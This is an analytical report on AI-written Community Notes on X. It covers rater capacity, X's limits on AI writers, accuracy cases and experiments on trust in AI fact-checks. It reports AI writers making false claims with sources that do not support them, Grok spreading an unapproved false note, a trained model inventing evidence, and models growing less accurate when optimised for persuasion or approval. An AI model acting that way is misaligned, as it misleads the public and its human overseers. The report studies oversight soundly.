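The largest feed for AI writers contained an average of 24,389 posts a day in June 2026. A language model could easily draft a note on every one, but people could not rate them all at that pace:

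| Ratings for each note | Ratings needed per day | Compared with 174,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the practical minimum | 244,000 | 1.4 times |
| 55, the average for AI notes | 1.3 million | 7.7 times |

Both rows leave no ratings for human notes. They also describe an extreme case, since many posts in the feed don't need a note.

The real volume in June was much lower. The Community Writer submitted about 1,400 notes a day, 41% of all proposals, so AI and human writers together proposed around 3,500. Spread evenly, 174,000 ratings would give each note about 50.

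Ten ratings are enough only for a note with almost unanimous support. In the earlier worked example, a note approved by 80% of raters in both camps failed with 20 ratings and passed with 40. At 40 ratings per note, the volunteers could handle about 4,350 notes a day, only a quarter more than the June volume.

Ratings are also spread very unevenly across notes. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study received an average of 59.5 ratings but a median of 22, because a few notes on popular posts attracted a large share. Many notes can therefore receive too few ratings even when the daily total looks sufficient.

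In principle, volunteers could rate many more notes. About 605,000 people rate or write at least one note in a month, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*. At 174,000 ratings a day, each person gives fewer than nine ratings a month on average. R Street assumes that a rating takes 1.5 minutes, so the average person would spend about 13 minutes a month. Supplying 1.3 million ratings a day would take each person more than an hour and a half a month on average.

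The limit is therefore how much time people are willing to give. In the 1.5 minutes, raters also have to read the post and the note, check the sources and choose reasons for their rating. Few people could check a disputed technical claim that quickly, so a panel could supply enough ratings without doing much checking.

### Harder claims receive fewer ratings

Volunteers also seem to avoid the notes that take the most work to judge. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, before X allowed AI note writers. Each post had at least one proposed note. They recruited 382 people to rate how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to fact-check, with two people judging each post.

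Notes were shown on 9.3% of the posts that participants judged easiest to check and 5.0% of those they judged hardest. People had proposed about as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but the leading note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not rise with difficulty, so Wack and colleagues conclude that raters were skipping the notes on harder claims rather than opposing them.

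The two people judging a post often disagreed about its difficulty, but random disagreement usually makes a real effect harder to detect rather than creating a false one. A more serious problem is that notes on harder claims had fewer links, and raters more often said those notes missed key points, so some of the difference may reflect weaker notes. "Laziness" is also a harsh name for the behaviour, since someone who can't tell whether a note is right may do better to skip it than to guess.

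Whatever the motive, the effect is bad for oversight because participants found the harder claims more believable, which made these posts more likely to mislead people. X had shown notes on only 4.6% of posts that were both hard to check and plausible, compared with 10.5% of those that were easy to check. AI writers can reduce the work of researching hard claims, but the shortage in this study was of ratings, so more notes alone would not fix it.

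### How X rations raters' attention

X limits the demand on raters by controlling admission, access to posts and the number of notes a writer may submit. Admission is the mildest control. Under the ClaimOpinion requirement that Miller and colleagues describe, at least 30% of a new writer's practice notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth. Most of the accounts that never reached raters had not failed this test. Thirteen did not finish their 50 practice notes, and 15 passed but submitted nothing.

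After admission, a writer starts with the feed where demand for notes is strongest. It gains access to larger feeds if raters approve enough of its work:

| Feed | Posts per day | Minimum sign of demand | Requirements for access | Share of posts with a shown human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests | None | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 100 notes written, hit rate of at least 5%, at most 10% rejected | 52.5% |
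| XL | 6,489 | One request | Same as Large | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect sign, such as a question to Grok | Same as Large, plus at least 100 more shown than rejected notes in 90 days | 73.4% |

The last column gives the share of all posts with a shown human note that also appeared in the feed. When sorting posts, X also considers how earlier requests from the same readers turned out.

The daily limit depends mainly on the writer's hit rate, which is shown notes minus rejected notes, divided by all counted notes:

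| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Shown minus rejected notes per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | Less than 1 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies a writer's potential contribution by 20. Human-written notes with enough ratings or a verdict have a hit rate of about 1.4%. An AI account with that rate would be held to the minimum limit of five notes a day.

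X also limits how quickly a writer can increase its output. A new writer may submit ten notes a day, and an established one can't exceed five times its recent daily average. If raters reject at least eight of the last ten notes that received a verdict, the writer's limit falls to two a day. X's developer documentation lists a cap of 250 submission requests a day, which conflicts with the maximum of 500 notes. One figure may be out of date or may not apply to every account.

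These limits control the quality of each account's submissions, but the formula doesn't include the number of available raters. If all 19 AI accounts active in June reached the maximum, they could submit 9,500 notes a day. At 55 ratings each, those notes would need about three times the daily supply of ratings. The two-week hit rate also leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. This is fair to a writer who covers obscure posts, but it means a shortage of ratings doesn't automatically reduce the number of new notes.

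The volunteers keep up largely because software filters what they see. They can reject a bad note that reaches them, but they can't correct the error when the software skips a misleading post or blocks an accurate draft. Human writers can add some of the missing notes, but they have no list of what the software skipped.

X could check the selection by sending raters a random sample of blocked drafts. A hundred drafts a day, with 40 ratings each, would use only about 2% of the daily supply of ratings. If raters approved many of them, X would know that its filters were too strict. X would still need independent fact-checkers to find accurate drafts that both the filters and the raters reject.

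### What clearing the backlog would achieve

R Street Institute projected that the backlog of AI-written notes would yield 6,193 more shown notes, more than doubling the 5,673 that X had already shown. The think tank called this estimate conservative, but the estimate assumes that no unrated note would end up with one-sided support.

R Street's own counts suggest that many would. X had shown 5,673 AI notes, raters had rejected 718, and the filter for split ratings had stopped another 15,459. That means only 26% of these notes were shown. If the unrated notes were shown at the same rate, X would show about 1,830 more, less than a third of the published estimate. The share of AI notes shown would rise from 18% to about 24%, compared with R Street's projection of 38%.

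The lower estimate still assumes that unrated notes resemble rated ones. The vaccine study gives a reason to expect worse results, because notes on hard claims are more likely to go unrated and may be somewhat weaker. But a good note may lack ratings only because it arrived late or few people saw the post.

The AI backlog is small compared with the volunteers' total work. Giving each of the 7,040 AI notes 40 more ratings would take less than two days of the volunteers' ratings. The human backlog is much larger. If 54% of the 312,137 undecided human notes also had fewer than ten ratings, giving those notes 40 more ratings each would take more than five weeks of all the volunteers' ratings. Many verdicts would also come after most people had seen the post.

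### Whether volunteers will stay

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that 1.408 million people had written or rated a note by June 2026, up from 1.28 million six months earlier. Contributors need a verified phone number and at least six months on X, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). X has already opened the programme worldwide, so the programme can no longer grow by adding countries and depends more on keeping its current contributors.

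Note writers have become less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The study did not cover whether people keep rating, which matters more for oversight.

AI writing could raise or lower raters' motivation. The main reward for rating well is permission to write notes, as R Street points out, and that permission may seem less valuable when AI accounts write most of the notes the public sees. Miller and colleagues expect the opposite effect, arguing that raters enjoy seeing a note they rated go public, which happens more often with the Community Writer's notes. They offer no retention data to test this.

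Most of the available evidence on motivation comes from note writers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* compared people whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for being shown with people whose first note scored just below it. Having the note shown raised the chance of writing another by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error ranged from a drop of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5. In May 2025, a fault briefly stopped notes from appearing on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Visible results may therefore matter to many volunteers, though more than half kept contributing without them, at least briefly.

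### Ways to make ratings go further

#### Reusing approved notes

False claims often reappear in nearly the same form, so one approved note could correct many posts. Li and colleagues propose that software find similar posts and attach the note, perhaps with small changes. A note about a photograph's origin is an easy case, because the origin is the same no matter who posts the photograph. The submission form in X's *Create Community Notes* already has a field for notes about images and video.

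But a similar post may not need the same correction. A note saying that a video dates from 2017 helps on a post that presents the video as new, but not on one that already gives the date. Li and colleagues warn that poor matches could damage trust, and suggest letting people vote against the match without voting against the note. Reuse also multiplies mistakes, since software could attach a false note to hundreds of posts after raters approve it only once.

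They also propose grouping nearly identical notes on a post and showing raters a small, varied selection. This would save people from rating the same argument repeatedly. But it would also let software make another decision that raters don't see, and a small difference in wording or source can make one note accurate and another misleading.

#### Sending raters to the best prospects

R Street recommends directing raters first to notes from writers with high success rates. It says the queue doesn't currently account for a writer's record, but Miller and colleagues report that X already gives top writers priority in the notifications it sends to raters. Giving these writers more priority would probably produce more shown notes per rating.

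The drawback is that past approval would decide whose notes get rated first. New writers and people who cover difficult subjects would wait longer for ratings, while large AI operators with good records would gain a further advantage. Reserving some of the raters' attention for notes on hard claims would be more useful for oversight, even if fewer of them reached the public.

#### Rewarding raters

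R Street suggests rewards such as badges, leaderboards, better statistics and free subscriptions, though it acknowledges that people may try to game the more valuable ones. Wack and colleagues point out that public leaderboards exist for writers but not for raters, and that nobody has a good way to assess individual ratings.

X can easily measure how often a rater agrees with the final verdict. Rewarding agreement would encourage raters to guess what others will say, which takes less effort than checking a source. A better test would mix in notes that experts had already checked and reward raters for rating those correctly. The cost of expert checks would limit the test's scale, and raters must not be able to tell which notes the experts had checked.

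#### Adding AI raters

R Street also proposes rating notes with several AI models trained on ratings from people with different political views. The models' early ratings would help people find promising notes sooner. These ratings would carry less weight than human ones, and X would label them in its data and check them regularly for bias. The models could rate every note, including those on obscure or difficult posts that volunteers skip.

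Li and colleagues want humans to keep doing all the rating for the sake of public trust. Another objection to AI raters is that one trained on past ratings would probably make many of the same mistakes as the Community Writer's filters, so its approval would add little independent evidence.

The risk of using AI ratings depends on what they control. If they only set the order in which people see notes, a mistake may delay a good note or leave it without enough ratings. If they count towards the score a note needs to be published, a false note could appear after fewer people had examined it. AI tools that point out possible flaws would leave the rating to people but make each rating take longer.

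## Checks on accuracy and reported errors

More ratings would improve oversight only if raters tend to approve notes that are true. Testing this requires checking notes against independent evidence, as medical researchers have done for human-written notes about COVID-19 vaccines. No expert audit of the AI notes shown on X appears to have been published, so most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from individual cases that journalists and researchers happened to find.

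### The benchmark from human-written notes

The best-known accuracy figure comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. John Ayers and colleagues collected Community Notes written between December 2022 and December 2023, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. Of the 45,783 notes, 657 dealt with COVID-19 vaccination, and the researchers drew a random sample of 205 of these. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged each sampled note's accuracy and sources (CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*).

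The reviewers found 200 of the 205 sampled notes (97.5%) entirely accurate, four (2%) partially accurate and one (0.5%) inaccurate. The partially accurate notes addressed conclusions that scientists still debate. Allowing for chance, the true share of entirely accurate vaccine notes was probably between 94% and 99%. About half of the sampled notes (49%) cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

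Laprevotte cites this result alongside earlier research in which professional fact-checkers and notes from the Birdwatch pilot agreed far more often than they disagreed. Both findings are good evidence that volunteers can write accurate notes, but weaker evidence that the ratings pick out the accurate ones. Neither UC San Diego nor CIDRAP specifies whether the sample contained only notes that X had shown. If it did, nobody checked the withheld notes for comparison, and the ratings would have done nothing for accuracy if 97% of those notes were accurate too.

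The notes may also have covered mostly easy cases. Nimit Desai, a co-author of the study, said they typically addressed obvious misinformation. This fits the later finding by Wack and colleagues that X was less likely to show notes on vaccine claims that were hard to check.

The *JAMA* sample ends nearly two years before X admitted its first AI writer, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of AI notes. The closest equivalent for AI is the test of GitSearch, whose notes scored 0.99 out of 1 for factual accuracy. But that test covered only 50 posts, and the notes never went to X's raters.

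### Wrong facts that raters stopped

The Tow Center looked at notes from the first eight AI accounts in the autumn of 2025 and found that "numerous" notes were inaccurate or left out crucial context, CJR reported. One note dated an incident involving ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, to 9 September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and attributed this to ABC News. Trump was then almost eight months into his second term. Another note called him a private citizen. Raters kept both notes from the public.

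The likely cause is that a language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date and can write as if that date were the present. ABC News may well have reported the incident, but the clause about the presidency probably came from the model. Raters who check sources quickly could miss an error like this, because the link can be real and support most of the sentence.

However, these mistakes were easy to catch, since almost every rater knows who the president is. They show that the panel can stop a glaring error, but they are weak evidence that it would stop a wrong casualty figure or a misread court ruling. The Tow Center also gave no error rate, and well over three-quarters of the notes in its analysis had no verdict yet.

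A single error rate for all AI notes would hide large differences between bots. The Tow Center found that raters approved some bots' notes much more often than others'. R Street Institute later found that the seven most productive AI accounts all had verdict success rates above 86%, while two small accounts had rates of 32% and 46%. Those figures measure approval, not accuracy, but they suggest that how a developer builds a bot matters a great deal.

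### The "No Kings" note

On 18 October 2025, crowds gathered across the United States for the "No Kings" protests. Organisers estimated that 125,000 people attended on Boston Common, a public park. In *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, Jacobson and Tuquero (2025) used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of the Boston crowd at about 11:35 that morning.

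Zesty Walnut Grackle, then the most productive contributor to Community Notes, proposed a note on a post with the clip. The note attributed the video to a 2017 protest in Boston and added that the new rally "was indeed a large event". It linked to Wikipedia, Reuters and USA Today. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that none of the links supported the 2017 date (quoted in The Alaska Current, 2025).

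Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, compared landmarks in the footage and found that the 2017 crowd had stood in a different part of the park. Four Boston television stations also aired similar views of the October rally the day it happened.

Raters never approved the note, but on 19 October an X account posted the MSNBC clip with a screenshot of the proposed note in one corner. In the caption, the account called the broadcast the "biggest FRAUD in American history". The screenshot still included the words "Not shown on X" and a notice that the note needed ratings.

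X's chatbot Grok also repeatedly told users that the footage was old, and BBC Verify concluded that Grok appeared to have taken the claim from the unapproved note. Pro-Trump influencers then shared screenshots of Grok's answers and the note. Senator Ted Cruz reshared a post containing the footage and asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". His post later disappeared. The AI account eventually issued a correction that included a screenshot of its mistaken note.

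The panel succeeded by X's measure, because the false note never appeared under a post. But the panel controls only whether a note appears there. More than a million people have joined the programme and can see proposed notes, and any of them can copy one. A reader who sees the copy elsewhere sees the familiar Community Notes format and may not notice, or care, that the panel never approved the text.

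Grok made the error more convincing. To someone who saw both screenshots, the 2017 date seemed to have two independent sources, but Grok had apparently copied the draft. Grok repeated the draft before raters reached a verdict, so the human check came too late to prevent this.

Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, told CJR this was the first time she could remember a false claim spreading from a note that people had screenshotted before raters finished with it. But AI writers have since produced far more drafts. In June 2026, contributors could read notes by X's own AI writer on roughly 36,000 posts, and the public never saw those notes.

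X's writer deletes a bad draft after a few ratings, but this doesn't remove screenshots of it, so checks before submission are more useful. The Community Writer's Screenshot Rejector, which requires a cited page to show the same video, would probably have blocked the "No Kings" note, but it screens only drafts from X's own program, and this note came from a different one. X could also stop Grok from using unapproved notes as evidence.

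### A comparison of models on political posts

Mahadevan's *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*, the largest published comparison of models' note-writing on political posts, includes a "factual accuracy" score that measures accuracy only indirectly. The study used 332 posts about US politics on which X had shown a note. Nine models each wrote a note for every post, working only from the post, with no web search. One of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, then compared the nine notes with the one raters had approved and scored each from 0 to 5 on factual accuracy, style, neutrality and how helpful raters would probably find it.

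Mahadevan also tested a full note-writing system, which searches for evidence, checks links and can decline to write. He ran it once with Opus as the writer and once with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model he had trained on 3,237 approved notes.

| Writer | Notes scored | Factual accuracy | Predicted helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 332 | 2.94 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5 alone | 332 | 2.82 | 2.40 |
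| Claude Opus 4.7 in the full system | 6 | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| Trained Qwen alone | 331 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Trained Qwen in the full system | 11 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The approved note served as the answer key, so the accuracy score partly measures agreement with the panel. A model could score well by repeating a mistake in an approved note, or lose points for correcting the post with different but equally valid evidence. Mahadevan acknowledges that the comparison doesn't test whether a cited page exists or supports the claim. He hid the models' names from the judge, Opus, and shuffled their notes, but Opus could still have favoured writing that resembled its own.

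Without web search, the models also had to answer from memory about events of the previous twelve months. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about the AI writers on X, which can look things up.

Mahadevan concludes that the system around a model matters more than the choice of model. This is plausible, but his main comparison supports it only weakly, because it compares the full system's notes on six posts with Opus's notes on all 332. Those six posts may have been the easiest to correct. He spotted this problem in another of his tests, where one model's lead over another vanished once he compared them on the same posts. The system also wrote no notes on 326 posts that had a note raters found helpful, mostly because it classed them as outside its subject.

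The result for Qwen is the most relevant to oversight. According to Mahadevan, the small model learned the style of notes that people had approved, with a direct correction followed by a link, but didn't learn to base its claims on evidence. Even when the system supplied evidence, the model copied some of it and made up the rest. The judge also gave its notes very low scores for helpfulness, so the model didn't fool its evaluator. A larger model with search tools, such as the version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data, may behave differently.

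Mahadevan used notes data from May 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all released newer models than the ones he compared, so his ranking is out of date.

### True notes that miss the point

R Street Institute looked at samples of AI notes that raters had rejected and found that many were factually correct but based on a misreading of the post. Examples include the notes on a meme joke and a security conference, and one that gave the precise source of a viral clip in a post that was obviously entertainment. Raters called the note unnecessary in about half of all "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, and R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings with that complaint.

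The think tank attributes these errors to AI writers' weakness with irony, rhetoric and implied arguments. An AI writer finds a statement it can check and checks it, even if neither the author nor the readers took it literally. Developers also build these programs to look for misinformation.

People made similar mistakes before AI began writing notes. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, examined notes on posts from US election day in 2024. Raters had approved 24 of the notes in its sample, but only 67% of those were on posts that made a checkable claim. One of the three posts with the most proposed notes was a picture of a dog posted by JD Vance, then a vice-presidential candidate. The panel filters out many unnecessary notes but has also approved some.

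When a fact-checking tool misreads a post, it can do more harm if the detail it gets right seems to confirm a falsehood. In June 2026, posts on X alleged that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes in the Los Angeles mayoral election. According to DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the tool that drafts X's collaborative notes checked whether the screenshot in one such post was real, but not whether Pratt had really received no votes. The screenshot was real, so the draft confirmed that a batch of results showed no additional votes for Pratt. Later versions of the note were accurate, and the mistaken ones were never approved.

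### Accurate corrections that never appeared

The Associated Press's automated feed updated the candidates in two groups, one minute apart, and someone took the screenshot between the two updates. The first group, which included Karen Bass and Nithya Raman, gained about 24,000 votes in total. Pratt was in the second group and gained 21,870 votes, more than either Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521).

Public evidence came from both political sides. Governor Gavin Newsom's office called the claim a lie. Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles under the Trump administration, reviewed the county's records and said every candidate had received votes in every update.

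DiResta examined 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim, which together had about 25 million views. She classed 51 of the notes as accurate, including 13 written entirely by AI accounts. X showed none of the 60. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no agreement between the two sides, and the bridging algorithm withholds notes that only one side supports.

The failure of all 13 AI notes would not be surprising by itself. In early 2026 X showed about 14% of AI notes, and at that rate about one group of 13 in seven would have none shown. The failure of all 51 accurate notes is harder to attribute to chance. Even if each had only a 9% chance of being shown, the rate for human notes at the time, the probability that all would fail would be below 1%. This calculation somewhat overstates how unlikely the result was, because the notes addressed the same claim and probably shared many raters,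 so their results were not independent.

Eight of the other notes argued that the false claim was true. Raters rejected at least one inaccurate note, which said only that Grok had confirmed the post. But the panel kept every note on this subject from the public, including the accurate ones.

A few months later, DiResta built her election bot, in which several models sort the posts, draft notes and check one another's work. She found that simple claims, such as when polling places close or what identification voters need, were relatively easy to check on official sites.

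Rumours about a suspicious event were much harder to check. Some turn out to be true, so a bot can't assume a new fraud allegation is false just because it resembles old ones. Someone who knows about the event has to investigate and publish an explanation. On election day the officials best placed to do this are busy running the election, and the bot often can't open what they do publish.

DiResta sees Rumor Control, a website that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran during the 2020 election, as a model for a better source. The agency was in touch with local officials and had the staff to answer viral allegations quickly. A site like this would help AI writers find the facts if bots could access it, but it would not help a well-sourced note that raters on one side refuse to approve.

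Other counts suggest that the Los Angeles case was not a one-off. In October 2026, NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false midterm claims it examined on X had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often somebody had proposed an accurate note. Research from 2024, before AI writers were introduced, comes closer to measuring that. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the Washington Post each found that X never showed most of the accurate notes proposed on political posts.

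### Which outcomes have been measured

The table sorts these findings by whether the note was accurate and whether X showed it.

| | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Human notes: 97.5% of the *JAMA* sample, if it contained only shown notes. AI notes: no measurement. | Human notes: most accurate notes on political posts in 2024. AI notes: 13 corrections on the Los Angeles count, and true notes on jokes. |
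| **Inaccurate** | Human notes: 0.5% of the *JAMA* sample, plus 2% partly accurate, on the same condition. AI notes: no measurement. | AI notes: errors about Trump's presidency, the "No Kings" note and the first collaborative draft on Pratt's votes. |

Researchers have measured parts of three cells in the table for human notes, though only on vaccines and politics. The table contains only examples for AI notes. The Los Angeles notes come closest to a count, but they concern a single rumour, which DiResta chose because the system had failed.

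The lack of known AI errors among shown notes is only weak evidence that those notes are accurate. When raters catch an error, their disagreement is recorded, but if raters on both sides believe a false note, there may be no complaint for a journalist to find. Collecting anecdotes therefore works worst for these false notes, which are the errors that matter most for oversight.

The decisions not to show accurate notes on X were also good in some of the examples and bad in others. Raters were right to withhold a serious correction of a joke, but the public needed the correction about Pratt's votes. An audit would have to record whether a note was worth showing as well as whether it was true.

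Such an audit is affordable. If 2.5% of shown human notes and 5% of shown AI notes contain an error, experts would need to check about 900 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. R Street's central estimate for professional checking is one hour per note at $55.11, so the audit would cost about $100,000. Checking the same number of withheld notes would double the cost, but it would show whether raters approve accurate AI notes more often than inaccurate ones.

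## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI fact-checks

Until someone does such an audit, laboratory experiments are the best evidence of how people respond to a wrong AI fact-check. Researchers can count how often participants accept a mistake. But most participants are paid crowdworkers who have to answer every question, so they may guess more often, or check more carefully, than volunteers on X do.

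### Over-trust in AI explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other crowdworkers had written, using Wikipedia, to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages or a short explanation in which ChatGPT gave a verdict based on those passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

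| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

Overall, the explanations helped about as much as the passages and saved time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted the false verdict about 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. Participants often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

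Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the rates in the table stayed the same but the AI was right 95% of the time. People who read explanations would then judge 84% of claims correctly, compared with 78% for people who read passages. But they would catch only 35% of the AI's errors, compared with 54% for the passage readers. A more accurate AI reduces the average harm from over-trust, but it doesn't help people find the remaining errors.

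*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which a representative sample of 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines. ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it called three true and four false and was unsure about 13. Seeing its checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Human-written fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points.

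ChatGPT's mistakes changed what people believed. Belief in true headlines that it had called false fell by 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9. The first case corresponds to a false note on an accurate post. However, the participants were deciding whether to believe the headlines, whereas raters know that their job is to judge the note.

Both experiments used a 2023 version of ChatGPT that is far less capable than today's AI note writers, but more recent studies suggest that people still trust AI too much. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different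 supporting material. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
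| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could be due to chance. The task resembles rating a technical note, since participants knew enough to follow the argument but not enough to verify it. Unlike raters on X, they could not open a source.

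*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check AI answers against a document. It reports that AI explanations made people rely more on the answers and made wrong ones harder to detect. Showing relevant passages from the document balanced speed and accuracy better, although reading the whole document may work better for complex checks.

One recent experiment is more encouraging. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Participants also saw how certain the AI was and could click to open two evidence documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information whether the AI was right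 or wrong. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-trust compared with showing only the verdict and the AI's certainty.

Easy access to the evidence may explain the better result. A note on X only links to its source, so raters have to leave the note to read the evidence. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues also hid the names of the sources, so participants couldn't accept a claim just because it seemed to come from Reuters. X could move closer to these conditions by showing the relevant passage from the source beneath each note.

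### What an AI label changes

X labels AI-written notes as such, which might prompt raters to check them more carefully. Experiments suggest that such labels can slightly lower trust, but there is little evidence that they help people find errors.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Participants gave AI-written health information an average trust score of 3.85 and human-written information 3.62. Text labeled "human" scored 3.80 and text labeled "AI" scored 3.67, regardless of who wrote it. Correctly labeled AI text scored 3.78, higher than correctly labeled human text (3.67). If raters on X react the same way, an AI label makes AI notes less appealing but doesn't remove their advantage over human notes.

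Lower trust in a text doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports a UK survey experiment in which the label had no significant effect on support for the policy described in the text. PsyPost describes another experiment in which 92% of participants believed the label, but it did not change how much political messages persuaded them. Chae and Tewksbury (2024) tested fact-checks in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. Across three experiments with 3,978 people, fact-checks still helped participants tell true claims from false ones when they knew AI was involved.

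That is good news for accurate notes, but it suggests a label would do little to protect people from a false one. Stronger wording may not solve this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that flattered its users. Among 2,610 participants, simply stating that they were dealing with an AI had no significant effect on how they saw it. More explicit warnings made people trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them.

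A source label might draw attention away from the argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to judge sound and faulty arguments. Without a label, participants were slightly less confident about faulty arguments (3.79) than about sound ones (3.90). When a label named a human, an AI or both as the source, confidence was not significantly lower for faulty arguments. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups could be due to chance.

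People also bring different assumptions to the label. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, a study of 291 US adults, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust in a fact-checker depended on how strongly its design triggered a "positive machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are accurate and impartial. According to the LSE USAPP blog (2025), AI fact-checking made Republicans more likely to share false information in a 2020 study, but familiarity with AI may since have changed such reactions. A label that affects left-leaning and right-leaning raters differently would change a note's score under the bridging algorithm, and could partly explain why Li and Bakker found almost no AI advantage among right-leaning raters.

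### How persuasion affects accuracy

The over-trust experiments used AI systems that were meant to answer correctly. Other researchers have told models to persuade people, which helps show what might happen when developers reward an AI writer for winning approval.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position, and the researchers measured how far participants' agreement moved on a 100-point scale. They also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, after testing this method against professional fact-checkers.

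The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing the models to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than instructing them to appeal to values or tell stories did. But it also made them less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others.

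One of their methods resembles how the Community Writer chooses between drafts. A reward model picked the reply most likely to persuade from at least 12 candidates, based on which replies had changed people's minds before. With open-source models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points but made the models slightly less accurate, lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

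False claims seem to have been a side effect of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Models changed more minds when they made more claims, and those that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. An AI writer could likewise make more false claims without being told to deceive, if raters reward specific detail and the model supplies more than its evidence supports.

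*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with people who earned money for persuading others. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and could earn money for being right. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

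| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude helped more than human persuaders when it argued for the truth and did more harm when it argued against it. Its messages were about five times as long as theirs and contained more words expressing complete certainty, which accounted for part of its advantage.

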